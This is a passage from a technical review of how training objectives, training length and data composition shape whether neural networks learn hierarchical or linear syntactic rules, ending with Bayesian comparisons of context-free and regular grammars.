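Murty and colleagues trained their transformers as language models, which predict every word of the statement and then every word of the question. Petty and Frank, like McCoy and colleagues before them, had trained networks only to produce the question. The difference is easy to write down. Take the sequence

my walrus does move the dogs that do wait . [marker] does my walrus move the dogs that do wait ?

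It has 21 items, counting the punctuation and the marker that asks for a question. The statement and the marker are items 1 to 11, and the question is items 12 to 21. The language-modelling error adds up the penalties for all 21 items:

−log p(s₁) − … − log p(s₁₁ | s₁, …, s₁₀) − log p(s₁₂ | s₁, …, s₁₁) − … − log p(s₂₁ | s₁, …, s₂₀).

The sequence-to-sequence error omits the first eleven terms and starts at s₁₂. The network still reads the first eleven items, but training does not penalize it for failing to predict them.

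Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives, where an objective is the error that training minimises:

| Objective | What the network does | What adds to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Predicts each word from the ones before it | All 21 items |
| Sequence-to-sequence | An encoder reads the statement and a decoder writes the question | Items 12 to 21 |
| Prefix language modelling | A single network reads the statement and writes the question | Items 12 to 21 |
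| Classification | Reads the statement and picks one of four auxiliaries | The choice of auxiliary |
| Cloze completion | Fills blanks in the question wherever an auxiliary could stand | The blanks |

They trained networks from five random seeds for each objective on English questions, German questions, passive sentences, tense reinflection, and a simpler agreement task in which the network sees only present-tense sentences. Training lasted 200,000 steps on the simpler task and 300,000 on the others, so every objective got the long training that Murty and colleagues had recommended.

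Nearly all the networks scored almost perfectly on the in-distribution test sets. Only language modelling gave high accuracy on the generalisation sets of all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense reinflection, and close to 100% on the other three. On every task, at least one seed trained with language modelling reached 100%.

The other objectives succeeded in only two cases, the prefix objective on passives and the sequence-to-sequence objective on tense reinflection. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the success on tense reinflection does not really reflect a hierarchical rule, and it also conflicts with Petty and Frank's result on the same task.

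The classifier's failure is less informative because it was tested on a kind of sentence missing from its training data. Only the copying examples had a relative clause on the subject, and these were left out because a network that outputs only a single auxiliary cannot copy sentences. McCoy and colleagues had added the copying examples to avoid this problem.

### How firm is the effect of the objective?

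None of the network settings that Ahuja and colleagues tried brought the other objectives up to the language models' 76% on English questions. They tested seven depths from 2 to 16 layers, between 2 and 32 attention heads per layer (a head is one of several attention mechanisms working side by side), and five sizes for the list of numbers that represents each word, changing one setting at a time.

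The prefix objective with twelve layers came closest, averaging 60%. Three of its five seeds generalised perfectly, so the other two must have stayed near zero. On German questions and passives, the prefix objective matched language modelling at some depths.

The prefix objective also gives the cleanest comparison with language modelling. The version that worked uses the same network and also processes the statement from left to right, so the only difference is that it has no penalty on the statement. Restoring that penalty helps a great deal on English questions at six layers, but the twelve-layer runs show that it isn't always necessary. A second version of the prefix objective, which let each word of the statement draw on later words as well, failed at every setting. Reading order may therefore be part of why sequence-to-sequence transformers do badly, since their encoders normally use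 words in both directions too.

Predicting the statement could affect how a network forms questions because it can require the network to link a verb to its subject. In *My walrus who does amuse the yaks does move*, the noun nearest the second *does* is *yaks*, so a language model needs some link back to *walrus* to predict *does* instead of *do*. A network trained only on its output isn't penalized for missing that link. When it later has to copy the sentence, it can reproduce *does* from the input without connecting it to *walrus*.

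This cannot be the whole explanation. In tense reinflection, the input sentence is in the past tense, so a model gets no practice in agreement by predicting it. Yet the prefix objective still did much worse on this task than full language modelling. Ahuja and colleagues propose more generally that phrase structure makes the whole sequence easier to predict. They test this by asking whether a hierarchical grammar is the simpler account of the data.

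The objective matters for older networks such as GRUs as well as for transformers. The GRUs at the end of the previous section had the same 300,000 training steps with either objective, but generalised hierarchically only as language models. On questions, however, networks can generalise hierarchically without language modelling, since McCoy and colleagues' GRU with location-based attention usually fronted the main auxiliary after sequence-to-sequence training.

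### Which explanation fits which failure

Putting the transformer results on English questions side by side separates the two explanations:

| Objective | Early stopping | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | Petty and Frank: 0.03% | Ahuja and colleagues: below 60% at every setting |
| Language modelling | Murty and colleagues: below 40% | Murty and colleagues: nearly 90%; Ahuja and colleagues: 76% |

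Petty and Frank's networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule mostly because of their training objective. Longer training or more layers would probably not have helped, since Ahuja and colleagues tried both without success. Murty and colleagues were right that stopping training early hides much hierarchical generalization, but they showed this only for networks trained as language models.

Early stopping seems the better explanation for the linear behaviour of DuSell and Cotterell's ordinary transformers on agreement and in whole questions. These were language models trained only until their in-distribution error stopped falling. But they chose the correct first auxiliary much more often than Murty and colleagues' models did at a similar point in training, and they preferred the hierarchical rule on German questions and passives with no extra training. How long a language model must train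 evidently depends on the task.

Neither explanation covers the seeds that never generalise. Ahuja and colleagues trained five language models on English questions with the same objective, architecture and number of steps, yet some reached 100% and others fell well short. Some of Murty and colleagues' models also failed, even at the best depth. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) traces part of this instability to the training sentences.

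It is also unclear why networks don't adopt the hierarchical rule straight away if language modelling favours it. Ahuja and colleagues leave this question open, though their pruning experiments found subnetworks for both rules long before the full network generalised.

Neither Murty and colleagues nor Ahuja and colleagues repeated Petty and Frank's experiments on negation or on words like *himself*. The linear results on those two tasks could therefore come from the objective, the short training or something about the tasks.

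### Adding meaning to the training signal

Children hear sentences in situations that help show what they mean, but the networks discussed so far were trained on words alone. In *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers* (2024), Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim tested whether training on meaning helps transformers generalise hierarchically, and found that it did. DuSell and Cotterell list training on semantic representations among the few special conditions under which common architectures have generalised hierarchically.

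A plausible explanation is that a representation of what *My walrus who doesn't sing does move* means has to encode that the walrus is the one moving, however many words separate *walrus* from *move*. Learning to produce such representations therefore encourages a network to connect the subject with the main verb, and the network could use the same connection to find the main auxiliary.

Meaning does not remove every ambiguity, though. Petty and Frank's task with *himself* also required logical representations as output, but those in the training data fit both rules, as the sentences did, and the transformers still followed the linear rule.

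### When syntax appears in models trained on ordinary text

All of these networks were small and trained on sentences from artificial grammars. Qin and colleagues caution that findings about grokking from such settings may not hold at larger scale. Ordinary text contains at least some examples that distinguish the linear rule from the hierarchical one, so studies of models trained on it do not isolate an inductive bias as the question task does. They can still show when syntactic behaviour appears.

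Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it, according to how often they occurred together in the training text. After *my zebra by the yaks*, a bigram model (n = 2) uses only *yaks*, so it assigns a higher probability to *swim* than to *swims*, in line with the linear rule. A 5-gram model uses *zebra by the yaks*, which includes the subject, but one more word between *zebra* and the verb would leave the subject out.

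*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared n-gram models with 1,418 snapshots of language models at different stages of training, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights. The language models' predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As each new resemblance grew, the earlier ones faded. Larger models moved further from the short n-grams than smaller ones did.

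In part of the study, Michaelov and colleagues compared a transformer with two other architectures, one of them a modern recurrent network, training six seeds of each on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two of these models had a correlation of at least 0.93. The researchers suggest that next-word prediction may therefore shape the sequence of phases more than anything else does.

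At the peak, word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together accounted for as much as 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. This share later fell but stayed above half even for the largest models. These figures describe average words in web text, where a good grammar and a good table of counts mostly give the same predictions. They do not show what a model does with the rare sentences where those predictions differ.

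Studies of grammar also find that models learn some things before others. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that models become sensitive to whether a verb takes an object within the first 100 training steps, and to finer classes of verb later. They learn relative clauses, which involve links between distant words, only after step 1,000. The order was the same in every training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) examines the features inside models at successive stages of training. In a model with about a billion weights, the features that mattered most for grammar after a billion words or word pieces responded to particular items, such as an irregular noun. By four billion, broader features had replaced them, such as one for nouns that name groups of people.

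Researchers can follow the order more exactly with artificial data. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, generated strings of 16 symbols from a tree with four levels of branching. They could cut the tree off at any level, leaving symbols related only within blocks of two, four or eight, and calculate the best possible predictions for each version. A transformer trained on the full tree first matched the predictions for the shorter-range versions and then moved up through the levels. In these strings, though, a higher level always connects more distant symbols, so the experiment does not show whether the network was progressing up the tree or just taking in longer stretches of the string.

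Not everyone agrees that models learn local patterns first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers trained on a small artificial language generalised first from its most abstract patterns, and that very local dependencies were not among the first things they generalised. The result was the same in six versions of the language that ordered its word categories differently. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) find that models improve on all the parts of a grammar in parallel, unlike children, who master simple structures first. They also prove that the language-modelling error for a grammar breaks down into the errors for its component grammars.

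Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. At the same stage of training, a model's predictions for common words can follow bigram counts while its guesses about a new combination of words follow broad categories. It is well established that average predictions go through n-gram phases, but this is weak evidence that a model starts with the linear rule for questions or agreement and later gives it up.

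*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of syntax appearing in a model of ordinary text. The model was BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden at random, trained on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. In every run, the error fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the fall, some attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones that differed only slightly.

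BERT's grammar improved alongside a visible drop in its ordinary error, whereas in structural grokking the transformers on the question task changed rules while their in-distribution accuracy stayed flat. This difference matters for anyone monitoring a training run. One likely reason for it is that real text includes sentences on which good grammar improves prediction, while the ambiguous training set, by design, has none that favour the hierarchical rule.

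Chen and colleagues then tested whether the grammatical attention was responsible for the grammatical ability. They trained BERT to minimise

prediction error + λ × attention to grammatical neighbours,

where a positive λ discourages such attention and a negative λ encourages it. Discouraging it throughout training kept the model from ever becoming good at the harder grammatical distinctions. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but the penalty also made it costly for BERT to consult the words most relevant to a prediction, which could harm its grammar for other reasons. And among ordinary runs with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention were not better at grammar.

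Encouraging grammatical attention from the start sped up early learning but made the final model worse. Discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than ordinary BERT at 100,000 steps, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. With the attention suppressed, the error took a sharp turn earlier, at around 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model learning another useful strategy that grammatical attention normally keeps it from learning. Suppressing the attention beyond that point made the model worse, and the attention did not properly recover after they removed the penalty.

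## Which training sentences lead a model to the hierarchical rule?

A language model is more likely to learn the hierarchical rule for questions if it also trains on statements in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, even though those statements don't show how to form a question. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, 2025, the published version of *Sometimes I am a Tree*) found this by changing only the training sentences and keeping the network and objective fixed. They trained transformers as language models for 300,000 steps, because earlier studies had seen hierarchical generalisation under those conditions. Their main experiments used the same 50 random seeds for each training set, enough to show how often models trained on the same sentences learn different rules.

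### Clauses in the middle and clauses at the end

Compare two statements:

My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.

My walrus who does amuse the yaks does move.

The first sentence is right-branching, so its relative clause comes at the end and nothing interrupts the main clause. The second has a centre embedding between *walrus* and its verb.

A bigram model can choose the main auxiliary in the first sentence, because the subject comes immediately before it. In the second sentence, the word before the main auxiliary is *yaks*, so a bigram model would favour *do*. Looking further back helps only if the relative clause is short enough, and relative clauses vary in length. *Who doesn't sing* puts three words between subject and auxiliary, and *who does amuse the yaks* puts five. The model also has to match two verbs with their subjects, and Qin and colleagues argue that a tree tracks these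 matches more efficiently than a table of neighbouring words.

### Changing the copies

In the standard question task, centre-embedded sentences appear only among the copies. Qin and colleagues made three versions of the training set. All three kept the original questions, but one had no copies, one had only right-branching copies, and one had only centre-embedded copies. Every network scored 100% on in-distribution sentences. On the generalisation set, the networks trained with centre-embedded copies mostly followed the hierarchical rule. No network trained on the other two versions scored above 75% on that set, so none of them had learned the rule.

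This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because networks trained without centre-embedded copies have never seen a relative clause on a subject. McCoy and colleagues added those copies to prevent this unfairness. With only right-branching copies, the networks chose the correct auxiliary about 25% of the time, as they would by guessing among the four auxiliaries, so they had not learned the linear rule either.

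A training set with 99% right-branching copies and 1% centre-embedded ones gives better evidence that the mix of copies changed which rule the networks learned. The 1% amounted to 500 sentences, and networks trained on this set consistently scored 0%, meaning that they followed the linear rule. Since they had seen the sentence type in training, unfamiliarity is a much less likely explanation for that score.

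Networks were also noticeably less likely to generalise hierarchically when 1% of the copies were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded than when all were centre-embedded. Qin and colleagues attribute such effects to competition between the two kinds of sentence. But the 50,000 question examples already consist of right-branching sentences, so the change raises the share of right-branching sentences in the whole training set only from 50% to 50.5%, and it is not obvious why that should matter so much.

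On questions, relative clauses where the main noun is the subject of the inner verb, like *that unlock the cabinet*, favoured the hierarchical rule as strongly as clauses where it is the object, like *that the bear uses*. On tense reinflection, both kinds favoured the hierarchical rule, but the subject kind had the stronger effect.

Training on centre-embedded copies is not enough by itself to lead a model to the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks and Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence transformers also trained on them, but most of those networks followed the linear rule, perhaps because their training did not require them to predict the statement.

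### The same test on verb tense

In tense reinflection, centre-embedded sentences can appear in the main task without giving the rule away, as long as the nouns before the verb agree in number. Qin and colleagues therefore dropped the copies and varied the share of centre-embedded sentences, with the total number of sentences fixed. They illustrate the two types with

The keys that unlock the cabinets are on the table.

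The keys to the cabinets are on the table.

They call the second type right-branching, although its prepositional phrase also separates the subject from the verb. Both sentences fit both agreement rules, because *keys* and *cabinets* are plural. The test sentences have the singular *cabinet* instead, so the linear rule gives *is*.

The networks favoured the hierarchical rule on test sentences with a relative clause whatever the training mix, but on those with a prepositional phrase only if centre embeddings made up a large enough share of the training data. A network trained mostly on prepositional phrases could therefore make the verb agree with *keys* in *the keys that unlock the cabinet* but with *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet*. Testing the network on only one of these constructions would give a misleading picture of what it had learned.

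With enough relative clauses in training, the networks extended the hierarchical rule to prepositional phrases, though no training sentence of either type favoured it over the linear rule. The bigram argument does not fully explain this, because the nearest noun in this training set always has the same number as the subject, so a model can choose the correct verb ending without using the sentence's tree structure. Centre embeddings must help in some other way, perhaps because the model still has to determine which verb ends the relative clause and which belongs to the main clause.

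### Runs that never settle

With the original question data, the runs looked almost identical until the training error levelled off. By then all of them scored 0% on the generalisation set, but after that they diverged. Generalisation accuracy rose in many runs but then fluctuated widely, and in some it was still fluctuating when training ended. Their in-distribution accuracy stayed steady throughout.

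Qin and colleagues measure this instability with total variation. They test each network on the generalisation set every 2,000 steps and average the size of the change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where |T| is the number of changes. Suppose two networks have these accuracies in five successive tests:

Run A: 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100%

Run B: 0%, 80%, 20%, 90%, 100%

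For run A, the total variation is (0 + 100 + 0 + 0)/4 = 25 percentage points. For run B, it is (80 + 60 + 70 + 10)/4 = 55. Both runs end with the hierarchical rule, but B goes back and forth before reaching it. A steady climb through 25%, 50% and 75% would also give 25, so the measure does not depend on how suddenly a network improves. In a real run of 300,000 steps, a single switch from 0% to 100% adds only about 0.7 points, because the average is taken over about 150 changes.

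Total variation was lowest when nearly all the copies were of one type, and higher for balanced mixtures. Every stable run finished at either 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. With 10% right-branching copies, some stable runs finished at 0% and others at 100%. Unstable runs tended to finish in between, and tense reinflection showed the same pattern. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the split is clear only after excluding the unstable runs.

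They conclude that the two kinds of sentence lead a network towards different rules, and that structural grokking results from competition between those rules. Without competing data, they say, a network learns one rule straight away. That would help explain why language models in earlier studies took so long to adopt the hierarchical rule. The experiments show that the mixture affects stability, because the researchers changed it directly. However, they inferred the competition inside the network from the accuracy curves.

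*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 80 seeds. The networks again clustered near 0% and 100% for several mixtures, but the pattern depended on depth. When 90% of the relevant data favoured the hierarchical rule, most six-layer networks reached 100% and a few were at 0%, while three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. An average of 70% can therefore mean either that about seven in ten networks learned the hierarchical rule or that all of them apply it inconsistently.

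Models trained on ordinary text vary less from seed to seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, covering five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found that training went much the same way for every seed apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in seed. The models grew more alike early on, diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again, though the smaller ones never completed this last phase. Both studies mostly measure behaviour on ordinary sentences, where the linear and hierarchical rules rarely give different answers and where Qin and colleagues' networks also agreed with each other.

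### How many sentence shapes?

Qin and colleagues found that training can also be stable when a network memorises sentence shapes instead of learning a general rule, if there are few enough shapes to memorise. They measured the diversity of a training set by counting its distinct syntax trees. *My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus* and *Your zebra eats some apples* count as one tree because they differ only in their words.

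The researchers then trained networks on 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded copies, varying only the number of distinct syntax trees among the copies. With very few trees, training was stable but the networks did not learn a general rule. With an intermediate number, training was unstable and relatively few runs settled on a rule. With many trees, training was stable again and the networks learned the hierarchical rule.

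To see what the low-diversity networks had learned, Qin and colleagues trained some on copies that all had the same tree. They then measured each test sentence's tree-edit distance from that tree, which is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other. The networks fronted the main auxiliary when the test sentence had the same tree or a similar one, but did no better than guessing when its tree was very different. They could therefore form new questions with familiar shapes, so they had not just memorised sentences. When the copies had five different trees among them, accuracy no longer depended on the distance.

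Diverse training data can lead a network to either rule, depending on the proportion of centre-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 99% right-branching copies, varying the number of distinct trees among the remaining 500 centre-embedded ones. Training was again least stable at intermediate diversity, but the networks with the most diverse data now settled on the linear rule. Diversity therefore determined whether a network applied one rule everywhere, but not which rule. This also explains why the networks trained only on right-branching copies did not learn a consistent rule. The main auxiliary always follows the subject noun in those sentences, so they had too little variety for a network to extract a rule.

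Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that diversity had a large effect on a related task. Transformers had to translate English sentences into logical notation. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases appeared only on objects, as in *Mary saw a cat on a mat*, while in the test sentences they appeared on subjects. To solve the task, a network has to treat *a cat on a mat* as the same kind of unit in both positions, although the task does not pit a linear rule against a hierarchical one.

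The researchers added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data step by step, but never the tested combination. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above and gives the average accuracy over 12 seeds.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the withheld sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing but more sentences of the same kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases like *eating a bone* on subjects | 6.2% |
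| The same phrases on objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The training set in the first row has 60% more sentences than the original, and models trained on the original scored 2.1%, so quantity alone did not help. The added tenses serve as a check because they vary the verbs but not the noun phrases. They brought a small gain, well within the variation between seeds. Phrases like *eating a bone* helped most once they were attached to both subjects and objects. Moisio and colleagues suggest that this gives a network evidence that subjects and objects accept the same kinds of phrase, which it can extend to prepositional phrases.

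Some kinds of variety in the training data can lower accuracy. In a second task, networks translated commands such as *run left* into sequences of actions, and the test was whether they could use a familiar verb in new combinations. Adding 90 invented verbs to the training data raised accuracy to 93%. Also adding 90 new kinds of verb phrase lowered it to 76%, probably because the data set stayed about the same size and so had fewer examples of each construction.

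### Does evidence from one construction carry over to another?

A child might never hear a question that distinguishes the two rules but still hear plenty of other sentences in which structure matters. If learners assume that one part of a language works like the rest, those sentences could be enough to teach them the hierarchical rule for questions. McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training GRUs without attention on questions and tense reinflection together. The data for one task included examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, while all the data for the other task fit both rules. They trained 100 networks with the disambiguating examples in the question data and 100 with them in the tense data.

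| Training | Ambiguous questions | Ambiguous tense |
|---|---|---|
| One task alone | 1% | 4% |
| Both tasks | 9% | 17% |
| Both tasks, with auxiliaries in all sentences | 1% | 99% |

At first there was little transfer. The question data had sentences like *my walrus does giggle* and the tense data had sentences like *my walrus giggles*, so the researchers added auxiliaries to the tense data to make the two more alike. Tense reinflection then rose to 99%, but questions fell back to 1%.

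The 99% probably comes from examples in the question data that closely resemble the correct tense answers, not from networks learning about agreement by learning about questions. The question data includes copies such as *my zebras by the yak do read*, in which *do* agrees with *zebras* and not with *yak*. Once the tense sentences also had auxiliaries, their correct answers took almost the same form. The tense data contains nothing similar that shows how to form the withheld questions. McCoy and colleagues therefore call the one apparent case of transfer "likely spurious".

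Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021), in *Structure Here, Bias There*, added passives as a third task and used GRUs with attention. They also trained networks on a version of the second task that followed a linear rule. Comparing the two versions shows whether the second task's rule matters or whether any extra sentences would have the same effect. The table gives the gain, averaged over ten seeds, in the share of withheld sentences that the networks got entirely right.

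| Ambiguous task | Second task, following the hierarchical rule | Gain over training alone | Gain over a linear second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Passives | 31 points | 35 points |
| Passives | Questions | 10 points | 17 points |
| Tense | Passives | 16 points | 6 points |
| Tense | Questions | 4 points | 4 points |
| Questions | Tense | 14 points | None |

Passives were the most helpful second task. Mulligan and colleagues suggest that tasks help each other when they share operations. Making a sentence passive involves moving a phrase, deleting one and making the verb agree. Forming a question also involves movement, though of a word, and tense reinflection also involves agreement, but those two tasks have none of these operations in common with each other. However, the passive data also had a higher proportion of disambiguating examples, which could explain its effect equally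 well.

In the last row, training on tense helped with questions whichever rule the tense data followed. The gain must therefore come from something other than the rule in the tense data, such as the wider range of sentences, which contain their own cues to structure. No combination made the networks follow the hierarchical rule consistently.

The tense results are hard to reconcile with McCoy and colleagues' 99%. Mulligan and colleagues' sentences all had auxiliaries, and their question data should have contained the same helpful copies, yet that data improved the tense results by only 4 points. The networks differed in their use of attention, and the later study's grammar was more varied, but neither study isolates the cause of the discrepancy.

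Direct evidence was much more effective. Five disambiguating questions raised first-word accuracy on the withheld questions from 36% to 47%, and a thousand raised it to about 90%. The benefit of a second task disappeared as the number of these questions grew.

### Adding pictures

Pictures may also provide evidence for the hierarchical rule. A photograph captioned *A cat with glasses walks* shows the cat walking, which could help a learner connect *walks* with *cat*. In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) trained transformers to caption images and tested whether they made verbs agree with the subject or the nearest noun. For comparison, they trained the same networks with random noise in place of each image.

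They used an artificial dataset and a natural one. The artificial set had 15,000 simple drawings of coloured shapes, with captions such as *two yellow circles with three blue hexagons take a photo*. The natural set had nearly 350,000 images with captions from the web. They measured preference for the hierarchical rule on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is chance.

On the artificial data, one network scored 90.6 after 100 training steps with images and 33.2 without. By 500 steps both versions were close to 100, so the images sped up learning without changing the end result. Most other image-processing components gave smaller early gains, and with a few of them, the networks with images scored well below those without by 500 steps. On the natural data, images made no substantial difference. After 10,000 steps, the same network scored 81.9 with them and 82.8 without.

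In all these comparisons, 1% of the training captions were disambiguating, so the drawings helped the networks learn faster from direct evidence. The comparisons don't test whether drawings lead networks to the hierarchical rule when the data fits both rules. Without any disambiguating captions, the networks trained on natural images did not come to prefer the hierarchical rule.

Kuribayashi and Baldwin suggest that natural captions are harder to match to their images. The caption *boys with eyes like that drive me crazy* goes with a photograph of a single boy, so counting the people in it would suggest a singular verb. The picture would help only a learner who already knew that *boys* refers to boys in general.

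## Is the hierarchical rule the simpler explanation of the data?

The answer depends on how much the rule has to explain. For questions alone, "front the first auxiliary" looks simpler, because it doesn't require identifying the main clause. But a language model has to predict every word of its training sentences, and a grammar with phrases can describe a varied set of sentences with fewer rules than a grammar without them. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this is why transformers trained as language models tend to learn the hierarchical rule. They compared grammars on two sets of sentences, and the transformers behaved roughly as the comparison predicted. Two sets are not many, though, and the result depends on how one measures simplicity.

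### Weighing fit against simplicity

Bayesian model comparison ranks explanations by how probable they are once the data are in. For a grammar G and data D,

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G).

The likelihood, p(D | G), is the probability that the grammar would generate exactly these sentences. The prior, p(G), is the grammar's probability before anyone has seen the data, and in this work it is higher for grammars with shorter descriptions. Their product is proportional to the posterior, p(G | D). All these probabilities are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms:

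log posterior = log prior + log likelihood + a constant that is the same for every grammar.

The scores are negative, and the grammar with the score closest to zero is the most probable. A grammar that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable, and one that scores 10 higher is about 22,000 times as probable.

A grammar can do badly by being too long or too permissive. A grammar that lists every sentence in the data fits perfectly but takes a very long description. One that allows any word to follow any other takes almost no description, but it spreads its probability over countless strings that never occur, leaving little for the sentences that do.

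### Grammars for the speech one child heard

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, applied this method to Chomsky's argument that children need an inborn bias towards structure. They asked whether ordinary speech to a child would lead an ideal learner to a hierarchical grammar, if the learner could represent both hierarchical and linear grammars and initially preferred neither.

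Their data were recorded sentences that adults said to a boy called Adam when he was between two and five. They removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complex ones, then replaced each word with its category, so that *eagles can fly* became "noun auxiliary verb". Each distinct sequence of categories is a sentence type. The remaining 21,671 sentences belonged to 2,336 types, and the main analysis counted each type once.

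They represented hierarchical grammars as context-free grammars and linear ones mostly as regular grammars. Here is a tiny grammar of each kind for sentences like *the walrus amuses the yak*:

Context-free: S → NP VP; NP → determiner noun; VP → verb NP

Regular: S → determiner A; A → noun B; B → verb C; C → determiner D; D → noun

Each rule, or production, shows what can replace the symbol on its left. Symbols that still need replacing, such as NP and A, are called nonterminals. A regular grammar builds a sentence from left to right, adding one word category at a time, so it needs one pair of productions for the subject's determiner and noun and another pair for the object's. The context-free grammar describes a noun phrase once and uses that description for both. Adding adjectives would therefore require changing the context-free grammar in one place and the regular grammar in two.

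Perfors and colleagues also included a memorised list of sentence types and, at the other extreme, a one-state grammar in which any category can follow any other. The table gives the log posterior of the best hand-built grammar of each kind. The smaller datasets contain only the most frequent sentence types.

| Sentence types | Memorised list | One-state | Regular | Context-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
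| 8 | **−116** | −130 | −138 | −182 |
| 67 | −1,480 | **−764** | −875 | −856 |
| 268 | −7,337 | −3,338 | −2,892 | **−2,730** |
| 2,336 | −85,730 | −40,365 | −27,779 | **−27,678** |

When the data contain only eight sentence types, averaging fewer than two words each, memorising them scores best. As the sentences become more varied, the context-free grammar scores best because it can cover new types with few new productions. On the full data, the best context-free grammar has 120 productions and the best regular grammar has 169. The regular grammar fits the data better by 415 log units, but its prior probability is lower by 516 log units. The context-free grammar is therefore ahead by 101 log units overall, which makes it more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the regular grammar.

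There might be a better regular grammar that nobody thought of. Perfors and colleagues tried to improve all their grammars by automatically merging redundant symbols, which widened the context-free lead to 311. They also had a program build regular grammars from scratch, but on the full data its best grammar scored worse than the best hand-built one. These searches covered only some of the possible grammars.

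The winning grammar also accepts *Can eagles that are alive fly?*, although the data contained no question of that form. The data did contain simple questions and noun phrases with relative clauses, and the grammar allows any noun phrase in a question. It rejects *Are eagles that alive can fly?*, the question the linear rule would produce.

However, the best regular grammars reject both questions, so they do not contain the rule "front the first auxiliary". None of these grammars connects a question with its corresponding statement. Perfors and colleagues acknowledge this and argue for the more basic conclusion that a learner could discover phrase structure from ordinary speech. Discovering phrase structure would make the hierarchical question rule easier to learn, since the rule refers to phrases, but their result doesn't compare that rule with the linear one.

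The result also depends on counting each sentence type once. When Perfors and colleagues evaluated the grammars on all 21,671 sentences, including repetitions, a regular grammar scored best by about 10,000 log units. Repetition gives more weight to the likelihood, on which the regular grammars score better, but doesn't change the prior.

Perfors and colleagues responded with a two-part model, in which a speaker sometimes builds a sentence from the grammar and sometimes repeats one from memory, as people presumably do with *How's it going?* Only the built sentences count as evidence about the grammar. The sentences aren't labeled, so the learner has to find the most probable way to divide them into the two kinds. The context-free grammar again scored better under this model, by 299 log units, although they could search only some of the possible divisions.

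### The same comparison for transformers

Ahuja and colleagues adapted the method to subject-verb agreement. They chose their simpler agreement task, which uses single present-tense sentences, because modelling sentence pairs, such as a statement and its question, would require a more complicated kind of grammar. Unlike the earlier study, theirs compares the two rules directly. A verb agrees with its subject in their context-free grammar and with the most recent noun in their regular grammar.

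The two grammars each generate 180 sentence types and share 120 of them. Those 120 fit both rules and make up the ambiguous training set. Two smaller grammars, without relative clauses, each generate 18 types and share 12.

The prior multiplies the probabilities of all the choices that go into writing a grammar down:

p(G) = p(|V|) × ∏ₖ [ p(Pₖ) × p(θₖ) × ∏ᵢ p(Rₖᵢ) ].

Here |V| is the number of nonterminals, Pₖ is the number of productions for the k-th nonterminal, θₖ holds their probabilities, and Rₖᵢ is the right-hand side of the i-th production. Ahuja and colleagues use a geometric distribution, p(m) = 0.5ᵐ, for both |V| and Pₖ. Adding one to either count therefore halves the prior, which lowers its natural log by 0.69.

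Writing out the right-hand sides lowers a grammar's probability more. The larger context-free grammar has 38 productions and 25 nonterminals, so naming one nonterminal has a probability of 1/25, which lowers the grammar's log probability by 3.2. The larger regular grammar has 63 productions and 41 nonterminals, so naming one lowers it by 3.7.

| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Posterior, 120 types | Prior, 12 types | Likelihood, 12 types | Posterior, 12 types |
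|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | **−1,006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Memorised list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

The memorised list has the best possible fit. It gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its log likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. The context-free and regular grammars fit less well because they also give some probability to the 60 types outside the training set.

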